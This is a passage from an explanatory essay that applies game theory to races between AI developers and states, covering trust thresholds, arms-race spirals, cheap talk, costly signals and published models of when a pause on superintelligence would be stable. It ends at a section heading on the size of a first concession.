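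There is still good reason to think that most developers are sincere about safety. A catastrophe would harm them too, and severe malevolence is uncommon, even if it is more common among leaders. Benign developers also race under pressure and release dangerous systems by mistake, so much of the conduct that alarms outsiders can be explained without bad intentions. Outsiders may also be too easily alarmed. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, reported in *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), respondents took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of friendlier signals. If people judge AI companies in the same way, they will tend to underestimate how many are benign.

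Sincerity matters less when competition forces a developer's hand or when someone else makes the decision. Owners, for instance, may overrule managers. Suppose A is 90% sure that B's chief executive is benign, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the owners will decide, and gives them only a 30% chance of being benign. A's trust in B is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

Certainty that the chief executive is benign would raise this only to 0.72, while learning that the chief executive has the final say would raise it to 0.90. In this example, A should spend its effort finding out who controls the decision.

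A foreign government can similarly mistake a company's motives for those of its home state. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, and that their motivations may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered. If a company speeds up its work to please investors, a rival state could mistake this for government policy.

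### The dispute over whether intentions can be known

All these calculations assume that A can estimate how often each type behaves in a given way. *Offensive realists*, a school of international relations scholars, doubt that such estimates can ever justify much confidence. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, taught in a seminar described by CNAS (2012) that the leaders of one great power can never know what a rival's leaders are thinking. Offensive realists conclude that a state should prepare for the worst and seek power over its rivals, because it cannot count on anyone to rescue it if it guesses wrong.

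Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He gave his reasons in a policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. Scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. Even a state that wants only security may attack a rival to get it.

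Rosato thinks behaviour is ambiguous because both peaceful and aggressive states have reasons to mislead. An aggressor may act peacefully to lull its victims, while a peaceful state may act aggressively to deter attack. Great powers rarely disarm much, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 states could not distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. Rosato sees an even bigger problem in the fact that leaders can be replaced or change their minds. In his later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), he argues that the United States and the Soviet Union remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions even as the Cold War ended.

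Glaser, Kydd and two other scholars responded to Rosato's article in *Correspondence* (2015). Yoder and Haynes set out the rationalist case against offensive realism, which is that a state can learn something useful without becoming certain. When a rational state sees a concession that benign rivals are more likely to make than hostile ones, it must revise its belief, so it cannot go on acting as if the worst case were certain.

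Offensive realists answer that no concession will be the right size, because a large one would be too dangerous for a benign state and a small one would risk so little that a hostile state could imitate it. In Kydd's model, however, both types lose equally if a rival exploits their cooperation, and only the hostile type also gives up a chance to gain by exploiting its rival. The benign type is therefore always more willing to cooperate, so there must be some level of stakes at which it will take the risk and the hostile type will not.

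Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states but may still describe how people behave. In their experiment, cooperation increased trust under the conditions Kydd's model predicts, but by much less than it predicts, and players who started with low trust found it much harder to cooperate. Some of this pessimism could be rational. If A had started out 80% sure that B was hostile, the pause in the earlier example would have raised its trust only to 60%. But starting beliefs cannot explain everything. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how states assess their adversaries, proposes that political leaders sometimes ignore costly signals and pay more attention to vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrate on military equipment. A president and the president's analysts could then draw different conclusions from the same conduct.

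Rosato's point about secret plans applies less strongly to companies than to great powers, because employees leave for competitors and courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. His point about changes of leader applies at least as strongly, because a company can acquire new owners or a new chief executive within weeks. If that happens to B, A can infer little about the people now in charge from its 96% confidence after the pause.

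## How much trust cooperation requires

In the earlier example, B's unilateral pause raised a suspicious A's trust from 20% to 60%. Whether 60% is enough for A to hold back too depends on how much A would gain by doing so if B is benign and lose if B is hostile.

### The trust threshold

Let *t* be A's trust in B, and assume for the moment that a benign B cooperates and a hostile B defects. With the payoffs for a benign developer given at the start, A gets 2 from cooperating with a benign B and −1 from cooperating with a hostile one. On average, cooperating is worth

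2*t* − (1 − *t*) = 3*t* − 1.

If A defects, it gets 1 when B is benign and 0 when B is hostile, so its average payoff is *t*, the probability it assigns to B being benign. Cooperating averages 3*t* − 1, which is at least as good when *t* ≥ 1/2, so A's trust threshold is 1/2. At 60% trust, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.6, so A should cooperate. At 40%, cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting 0.4, so A should defect.

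The same reasoning works for any stag hunt. Let *G* be how much better off A is returning a rival's cooperation than exploiting it, and *L* how much worse off A is holding back against a rival that races than racing too. Cooperating gains *G* with probability *t* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *t*, so A should cooperate when

*t* ≥ *L* / (*L* + *G*).

In the example, *L* and *G* are both 1. If A loses 3 instead of 1 when exploited, the threshold rises to 75%. If A loses 99, as it might when the rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage, A needs 99% trust. With *L* at 1, raising the payoff from mutual cooperation from 2 to 4 raises *G* to 3 and lowers the threshold to 25%. But a larger shared gain doesn't lower the threshold if the reward for exploiting a cooperator grows by the same amount.

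### How doubt spreads

The threshold assumes that a benign B will cooperate, but B must also trust A enough to do so. Suppose A's trust in B is 80%, but A thinks there is an even chance that a benign B distrusts A too much to cooperate. A then puts the probability that B will cooperate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, which is below the 50% threshold, so A defects. Even if B is benign and trusts A just as much, it has a good reason to defect as well if it guesses how A is thinking.

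Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how far this can go. Two countries decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. Building costs a country *c*, which only that country knows and which includes political and moral reluctance as well as money. A country that builds alone gains μ, and one that fails to build when its rival does loses *d*. If a country thinks its rival will build with probability *p*, it should build when

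*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)μ + *pd*.

A country whose cost is below μ is hostile, because it builds whatever its rival does. If *d* = 10, μ = 0.08 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, only 1% of countries are hostile. But a 1% risk of facing one makes countries with costs up to 0.18 build, which raises the share that builds to 2.2%. That higher risk leads more countries to build, and the share climbs to 3.8%, then 5.7%, and reaches 100% after fourteen steps. An arms race is certain, even though in 98% of pairs neither country is hostile.

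Baliga and Sjöström prove that the spiral draws in every country if *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of countries with costs no higher than *c*. This condition requires enough slightly less reluctant countries at every level of reluctance to frighten the next ones into building. If the benign 99% all had costs between 4 and 6, none would build unless it thought its rival was at least about 40% likely to build, so the spiral would never start. For the same reason, Kydd's early model, which has only two types, contains no such spiral when hostile states are rare. The spiral also can't start if everyone knows one country's preferences, so in this model a single developer that could prove its good intentions might be enough to prevent it.

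### When talking helps

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which cheap talk works. This is surprising because every country in the model wants its rival to hold back, so one would expect them all to profess peace and none to be believed. In the example, the equilibrium divides countries into the 14% readiest to build (including the hostile 1%), the next 6%, and the most reluctant 80%. The readiest and the most reluctant both call themselves doves, while the 6% in between call themselves hawks. If both countries say they are hawks, both hold back. If only one does, both build. If both say they are doves, the most reluctant hold back and the readiest build.

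The hawks talk tough because they mainly want to match whatever their rival does, and this message leaves them in no doubt about what that will be. The countries most ready to build talk peace to catch reluctant ones unarmed. Once the hawks have identified themselves, the doves no longer include the countries only slightly more ready to build than the reluctant majority, and the chain of fear breaks. Neither country builds in about 65% of pairs, compared with none before. If only one country in a thousand were hostile, the figure would be 86%.

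Reluctant countries are still sometimes betrayed. In 22% of pairs in the original example, one country holds back and the other arms. Baliga and Sjöström show that some such betrayals are unavoidable in any equilibrium where talk prevents an otherwise certain arms race. Talk also does nothing if both countries are known to be in a prisoner's dilemma, and there is always another equilibrium in which both countries ignore it. As illustrations, Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler, who in 1935 signed a naval accord limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's without meaning to keep it, and Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later reached successful arms agreements with it. These two cases show that how peaceful a leader sounds is a poor guide to type, though they cannot confirm the theory.

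### When talking does not help

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, two states are both affected by how much military technology favours the attacker, but each has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of this. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if the technology favours the attacker and a stag hunt if it does not.

Suppose two rival states each estimate a value that is negative in a prisoner's dilemma and positive in a stag hunt, and their estimates are off by at most 1. A state with an estimate below −1 knows it is in a prisoner's dilemma and defects. A state with a slightly higher estimate thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be lower or higher than its own. If every state with a lower estimate defects, it faces at least a 50% chance of defection, so it defects too if its trust threshold is above 50%. The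 same reasoning then applies to each higher estimate in turn, without limit. Even a state with an estimate of 10 defects, although it is certain that the game is a stag hunt and that its rival is certain of this too.

To reach that conclusion, the state would have to work through dozens of layers of beliefs about beliefs, which no leader does. Acharya and Ramsay offer the layers as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions of one another. Their result also depends on the threshold, because cooperation can survive when it is below 50%. The payoffs used at the start of this section put it at exactly 50%.

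In Acharya and Ramsay's main examples, talk doesn't produce cooperation when only one state can speak, even if it can choose from a long list of messages. When both can speak but each has only two possible messages, they prove that talk fails if trust thresholds are above 7/8 and each state always prefers its rival to cooperate. They leave open whether a richer exchange would work. Talk succeeds in Baliga and Sjöström's model because countries there, unlike Acharya and Ramsay's states, differ in how much they value knowing what their rival will do, which gives some of them a reason to send different messages.

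AI developers may be unsure both what their rivals want and how large an advantage the technology will bring. Negotiations might ease doubts about motives if hostile developers are rare. A test whose results both sides can see would probably do more than negotiations to ease doubts about the technology, because differences between private estimates drive the spiral.

### Which game an AI race is

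No amount of trust can justify restraint in a prisoner's dilemma played once, so it matters whether an AI race is one. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives a simple condition for when it is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose between a careful baseline and an accelerated programme. The country that gets AGI receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the danger.

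Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this increase is more than *c*, and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is less. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the increase is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 1 and a stag hunt when *c* is 4. An AGI race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is small enough compared with the prize, despite the title of Abraham and colleagues' report.

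These payoffs also imply a trust threshold of

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*,

which is 50% when *c* is 4 and 25% when it is 8. When *c* is 1, the formula gives 200%, so no amount of confidence in the rival is enough.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds in which countries earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If each country must choose one policy for the whole race, careful development can be stable even when the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* = 1 again and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if a careful country facing a careful rival earns at least 0.11 more in each round without AGI than it would by accelerating. That could happen if customers prefer reliable products, though nobody knows whether the difference would be large enough.

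In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions made by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If so, a rival that expected to lose might attack data centres before the project was finished. A system able to overpower every army would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. Winning the race could therefore endanger the winner almost as much as losing it.

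In their example, the payoffs are 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (These figures assume that their table lists the column player's payoff first, as their argument requires.) This gives *L* = 1 and *G* = 8, so the threshold is only 11%. They conclude that states could cooperate even if their checks on each other were imperfect.

Another of their examples implies a much higher threshold. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally disastrous even if China keeps control. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state concerned only with survival would race. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% confident that China would too.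 More generally, if racing has a probability *r* of ruining the racer, such a state must have a confidence of at least 1 − *r* that its rival will hold back. The race is a trust dilemma for any *r* above zero, but if *r* is small, the state may be unable to reach the required confidence. Adding the risks of war and a coup might raise *r* to 60% and lower the threshold to 40%, but Katzke and Futerman do not estimate these risks.

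### When a state would pause on its own

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligence. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe. In the model, a state gets 1 for winning the race safely, 1 − *W* for losing it safely and −*C* if anyone loses control. Pausing makes a state's technology completely safe but slows the state down. If a state races and wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

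The formulas give three ranges of *C* for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. Sharing the prize makes pausing easier to achieve. If *W* falls to 0.7, the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A lower risk makes a joint pause harder to sustain. If racing carried a 5% chance of losing control instead of 15%, *C* would have to be above 2.9 before two states would pause together.

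The table shows one state's payoffs in each model. The last column shows how confident the state must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. This is the trust threshold if benign rivals always hold back and hostile ones always race.

| Model | Both hold back | Holds back alone | Races alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 | Never enough |
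| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11% |
| Roussel and colleagues, *C* = 2 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 79% |
| Roussel and colleagues, *C* = 4 | 0.50 | −0.31 | 0.20 | −0.18 | 31% |

Abraham and colleagues' model never gives a state a reason to pause while its rival races, because the rival's racing already exposes both to the full danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a state that pauses might still win and prevent a disaster. If one state in this model has a lead of 0.2 and *C* is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard exploits this by racing. Trust cannot help here, because the leader already knows that the laggard will race. Roussel and colleagues' model is more realistic if the danger comes from the first superintelligence. If accidents and wars can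 start in any laboratory, a state gains less safety by pausing alone.

### What the disagreement is about

The models share the same logic but use different quantities. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a winner that raced has a 15% probability of losing control, while Abraham and colleagues include this probability in *c* without giving a number. Katzke and Futerman take no position on it, but argue that it must be higher if superintelligence can overpower every army, because such a system would probably have to improve too fast for its makers to keep up.

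The value of winning matters just as much. Abraham and colleagues put no limit on the size of the prize, so a big enough prize always turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security above all, which leaves little reason to race once everyone else has stopped. A government that wanted wealth or dominance for its own sake could accept all their claims about danger and still race. So could a company, especially if most of the harm would fall on others.

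All three models also assume that both sides believe the same numbers. This is a serious limitation, which Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both acknowledge. With the RAND payoffs and an extra prize of 2, if one country thinks *c* is 4 and the other thinks it is 1, the less worried country will accelerate whatever the other does, and the more worried country, if it knows this, will accelerate too.

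Doubt about the other side's beliefs can be enough to make both countries accelerate. Suppose both think *c* is 4, but each believes there is a 60% chance that the other thinks *c* is 1. Each then considers its rival at most 40% likely to show restraint, below the 50% it needs to show restraint itself, so both accelerate.

Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year. This is reasonable evidence that many people take the danger seriously, but it does not show that any government values avoiding a disaster more than 1.6 times as much as a safe victory, or that its rivals know it does.

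## Which signals of good intent can be believed

A developer that fears disaster more than it wants victory still has to convince its rival of this. Saying so isn't enough, because a hostile developer would say the same. If A holds back whenever B claims good intentions, a hostile B gets 2 by claiming them and then racing, compared with 0 if both race. A therefore learns nothing from B's claim. Game theorists call such statements *cheap talk*, meaning that they don't directly change anyone's payoffs, don't commit the speaker to anything and can't be verified by the listener.

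### What talk can still do

Talk is more useful when the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel calculated how much more useful in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Their model fits a developer, B, that has tested a new kind of AI system, knows how dangerous it is, and can tell its rival, A. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A wants its precautions to match the danger, but B wants them to exceed it by 0.1 because precautions slow A down.

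If A believed B's exact figures, B would add 0.1 to each of them. A would learn to subtract it, B would add more, and the figures would soon carry no information. Vaguer reports can still be informative. In one equilibrium, B reports "low danger" below 0.3 and "high danger" above it, and A responds with precautions of 0.15 or 0.65, the average danger in each range. When the danger is 0.3, B would like precautions of 0.4, halfway between A's two responses. B prefers the lower response when the danger is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, so it never gains by lying.

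In general, the dividing line falls at 1/2 − 2*b*, where *b* is how far B wants to push A beyond the right level. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the line is at zero and A should ignore whatever B says.

Motives are much harder to communicate credibly than danger, because B wants A to hold back whether B is benign or hostile. Baliga and Sjöström's model of hawks and doves is an exception. Talk works better when both sides want to avoid the same accident. CSET notes that the United States benefited from a direct hotline to Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline doesn't prove either side's good intentions, but it lets each side explain an alarming event before the other reacts.

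### What makes a cost informative

Like the used-car guarantee, an expensive act can be more convincing than words if it costs one type more than the other. Michael Spence showed this for education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the better workers 0.5 and the others 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, a better worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1. The others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't get the education. Employers can then treat education as a sign of ability, even though in the model it teaches nothing useful.

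If education had been equally hard for everyone, it would have revealed nothing. Developers with the payoffs used so far have the same problem. A benign B gains 2 from being believed, because both developers then hold back instead of racing. A hostile B also gains 2, because it can exploit A. Both types would therefore publicly burn money worth 1.5 to be believed, and neither would burn 2.5. To separate them, the signal has to hurt the hostile type more. If a pause sets a benign developer back by 1 and a hostile one by 3, only the benign one will pause, as in Kydd's game.

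A signal can also work by changing the sender's later incentives. Suppose B signs a contract that fines it 1.5 if it races while A holds back. A hostile B would then get 0.5 from exploiting A and 1 from returning A's cooperation, so it would cooperate. Both types are willing to sign, so the signature doesn't change A's trust in B, but A can safely hold back anyway. A fine of 0.5 would be too small, since a hostile B would still get 1.5 from exploiting A. If the fine applied even when A raced, B would get −1 from holding back alone and −1.5 from racing, so it would hold back and A could exploit it.

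A costly signal should therefore make A more willing to cooperate only if the hostile type would lose sufficiently more by sending it than the benign type would, or if the signal gives the sender a reason to keep its word later.

### Four kinds of cost

James Fearon applied these ideas to international crises in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). He distinguished *sinking costs*, which a state incurs whatever happens next, from *tying hands*, which creates costs only if the state backs down. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek pointed out that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the amount depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost. The AI examples below follow suggestions by CSET.

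| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Depends on later conduct? | Arms example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | When it sends the signal | No | Building a nuclear base to protect an ally | Building a large facility for testing models |
| Installment | Later | No | Keeping the base running | Accounting year after year for the use of AI chips |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays if it breaks its word | Promising in public to defend the ally | Promising in public to test every model |
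| Reducible | When it sends the signal | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters before a possible war | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Installment costs can be large. According to Quek, the special facilities for holding nuclear weapons at existing airbases cost $384 million to build, while running a single NATO nuclear base costs roughly $260 million a year. But the sender may be able to stop paying, so a sensible receiver discounts the promised payments. If B promises five yearly payments of 1, and A thinks there is a 20% chance each year, including the first, that B will stop for good, A should expect a total of only about 2.7. Quek therefore thinks some installment costs need support from a mechanism that ties the sender's hands.

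Reducible costs work by making a threat or promise easier to carry out. A government that has built shelters has already made some of the preparations it would need for a war, so its threat to fight is more believable. Likewise, an AI developer's promise to test carefully is more credible if the developer has already bought the equipment and hired the staff, and they are of little use for anything else.

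Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he warned that it might mean months of sacrifice, which is an installment cost. He also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which is a reducible cost because it would have meant fewer casualties in a war. Soviet intelligence then reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, which Quek also treats as a reducible cost. Shortly afterward, Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement. He had also just learned that American forces were on higher alert, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him.

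Sunk and installment costs can only inform the receiver, so they must be harder for a hostile sender to bear than for a benign one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that such costs could reassure a state that fears domination, since an aggressor might accept almost any cost to gain the ability to dominate. Tying hands and reducible costs can also change the sender's later preferences.

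Quek tested all four in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The description gave X one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Their average ratings were:

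| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and firmly tied hands both made signals more credible. When the cost was paid in installments, the difference in credibility between a high cost and no cost was small enough to be due to chance. Low-cost signals were no more credible than costless ones, except when the sender could recover the cost. Quek suggests, following Fearon, that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is not committed enough to send a stronger one.

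The evidence for reducible costs is weaker than it looks, because wording alone must have affected the ratings a good deal. X bore no cost in any of the four "no cost" versions, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. A low reducible cost scored 4.04, less than the no-cost threat in the version about tying hands. All four experiments were also about threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently. If they judge them the same way, a developer that pauses for a week or two may get no credit for it.

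### Applying the test to AI developers

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, was the first extended attempt to apply these four kinds of cost to AI. It defines a costly signal as one whose sender incurs a cost for failing to make good on a promise or threat. That fits tying hands well, but a sender bears sunk and installment costs whether or not it keeps its word. The definition also leaves out how the cost differs between types of sender, which a rival must know to tell whether a costly act is reassuring.

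A hostile developer wants its products to work, so it may build a testing facility as readily as a benign one. From licensing and registration, which CSET lists under sunk costs, a rival can learn something about the government that introduces them but little about any one company, because the law makes every company comply. A public commitment to test models binds a company only as far as customers, staff or regulators would punish a breach, which depends partly on whether companies have got away with breaking earlier promises. Even for states, public pressure may be weak. Quek cites a study by Marc Trachtenberg of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that the political damage from backing down played a crucial role in any of them.

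Accounting for AI chips can help show good intent because it burdens a dishonest developer more than an honest one. Both must pay for the paperwork and give up some privacy, but a developer that is secretly training a forbidden system must also risk exposure or abandon the project. This works only if the accounts are hard to falsify.

A CSET case study on the release of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cites Anthropic as an example of restraint because it delayed its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similarly capable product. The study treats what Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. (Toner sat on the board of OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, at the time.) A company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to give up a lead, so the delay would be good evidence of restraint if outsiders knew that Claude had been ready. But a company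 that was still fixing its product would also release it late, and could later call the delay restraint.

A government's conduct can also weaken a company's signals. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo had mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. To such observers, a company's pause means less if its government is buying military AI at the same time. CSET suggests that companies and governments can make their commitments more credible by sending compatible messages, and recommends exercises in which officials practise reading each other's signals. It also warns that signals can do unintended harm. When the United States promotes "democratic AI", for example, it may alienate partners that do not share its principles and invite charges of hypocrisy.

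### How signals wear out

A signal that separates benign from hostile developers this year may not do so next year. Rosenstock explains why, starting with a game in which one person sees how a coin lands and sends one of two messages to another, who guesses the result. If both gain from a correct guess, either message can come to mean heads, depending on how people in the community use it. Repeated correct guesses settle that use. Likewise, publishing a safety report could come to mean that a developer is careful if careful developers are the ones that publish at first.

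People then begin to reward the report itself, so careless developers start publishing reports too. Rosenstock connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a British colonial government that wanted fewer cobras paid a bounty for dead ones, and people bred cobras to collect it.

How quickly a signal loses credibility depends on how easily others can fake it. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle cannot copy the leap. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, which some harmless frogs copy. Rosenstock regards the sacrifice a signal requires and the difficulty of faking it as two ways of looking at the same thing. In a model she built with Cailin O'Connor, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can apologise after defecting. Cooperation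 can evolve if apologies either require a large sacrifice or are hard to fake, as long as the players meet often enough and some are willing to risk accepting an apology.

A signal that is adequate for ordinary business can be useless when a mistake would be disastrous, because the receiver needs more trust before it acts and can therefore tolerate fewer fakes. Suppose A starts with 80% trust in its rival and every benign developer publishes a safety report. If A needs 90% trust before it will hold back, the report is good enough until about 44% of hostile developers publish one too. If A needs 99%, the limit is about 4%.

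Outright lies tend to make a signal meaningless, so Rosenstock expects lasting deception to be subtler. A shopkeeper who sells 2 kg of rice as 5 kg soon loses customers, but a manufacturer can shrink its packets little by little. AI developers know far more about their systems than their audience does, and can publicise a good score while omitting a bad one on a related test. They can also release results through academic channels, where readers expect disinterested research. Rosenstock suggests relying on a variety of measures, because they are harder to game together than any single one.

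### When a true warning looks like a trick

A developer that discovers a real danger will find it especially hard to warn a rival credibly. If B warns A that their technology is about to become uncontrollable and A slows down, B gains ground, so A has reason to suspect exaggeration even when B is telling the truth. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem for two competing developers, each with a private early-warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

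One result is a *hysteresis trap*. Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. In the model, developers fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk threshold for acting so high that even compelling warnings don't reach it.

Whether rival developers do a safety project can depend on whether they have both already started it, as an example with invented numbers shows. The project costs a developer 1 and prevents an accident that would cost it 10. Doing the project alone costs a further 4 because the developer falls behind, while being the only one to skip it is worth 1 because the developer gets ahead. A developer will start alone only if the risk of an accident is above 50%, because 10 times the risk has to exceed 5. If both are already doing the project, each will continue as long as the risk is above 20%. At a risk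 of 35%, two developers with the same evidence would therefore continue if both had started, but neither would start if neither had done so already.

The model's other main result is that developers can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe. Suppose B runs ten independent tests, each of which gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the system is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. A initially puts the chance of danger at 20%. If B chose one test in advance and its result was alarming, A's estimate would rise to 60%. If A knows that B ran all ten and published only the worst, the estimate rises to 28%, because even a safe system produces at least one alarm in ten tests 65% of the time. If B had published all ten results and six were alarming, A would be more than 99% sure of the danger.

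According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. This is discouraging for the leading developer, because it may be the first to find a new danger and its rivals may have nothing comparable to test.

In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced an "automated research intern" while raising unresolved questions about the safety of AI that helps to build its successors. Two days later, the company announced that an unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' most famous open problems. Outsiders could read the safety questions as advertising for a powerful product, or the announcements as an honest account of fast and worrying progress. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, rejected a pause in AI development for a different reason, saying that "the Chinese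 won't pause".

Even a warning that everybody believes can fail to slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", an AI disaster serious enough to frighten everyone but too small to end the race. In its winner-takes-all model, such an event makes developers think the technology is more dangerous but does little to reduce the pressure to deploy it first. If each developer thinks it is more likely than its rival to get things right, the warning even speeds up the race, because the rival's victory now looks worse. A warning shot helps if it leads governments to make developers liable for harm, or leads developers to share the prize.

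### Receivers who do not want to believe

The analysis so far assumes that the receiver considers how likely each type would have been to send the signal. Real receivers are less consistent. Quek had earlier run signalling games for real rewards, in which he gave some players a stronger reason to fight. Those players paid for signals more often, as the theory predicts. But their opponents were just as likely to give way without a costly signal as with one, and a threat that cost nothing deterred 51% of recipients online and 56% in the laboratory.

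People's existing views also affect how they interpret a signal. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Costly signals were more likely to change the minds of trusting people, who needed reassurance least, than of suspicious people, so the signals pushed opinions further apart.

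Suppose one observer's trust in a rival is 20% and another's is 60%. If both think a benign rival four times as likely as a hostile one to make a certain concession, their trust rises to 50% and 86%, and the gap between them narrows slightly. But if the suspicious observer thinks a benign rival only 1.2 times as likely to make it, that observer's trust rises to just 23%, and the gap grows from 40 points to 63. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the experiments.)

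Suspicion can be rational, since a hostile government might well sign an agreement to escape sanctions. But people misjudge concessions when they decide how much one is worth by whether they like what it implies, which Kertzer and colleagues call motivated reasoning. Unlike the general negativity bias that Kim found among Americans, motivated reasoning makes some people too suspicious and others too trusting.

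Officials, who negotiate arms agreements and may have access to intelligence, may not judge costly signals any better than the public does. Quek cites a study in which a very senior elite sample responded to such signals much as a national sample did. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a sender has to know something about the outlook of the people it wants to reassure. For example, an AI developer that pauses may reassure the safety researchers at a rival company, who were already inclined to trust it, but not the executives who decide whether to race.

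## Building trust through small steps

The executives who decide whether to race may be the hardest people to reassure, so a developer trying to win them over must choose its first concession carefully. A concession may be too small to prove anything or large enough to be ruinous, but Kydd's reassurance game implies that some size in between will work. The model also shows how to calculate that size and why it is harder to get right when trust is low.

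### How large the first step should be

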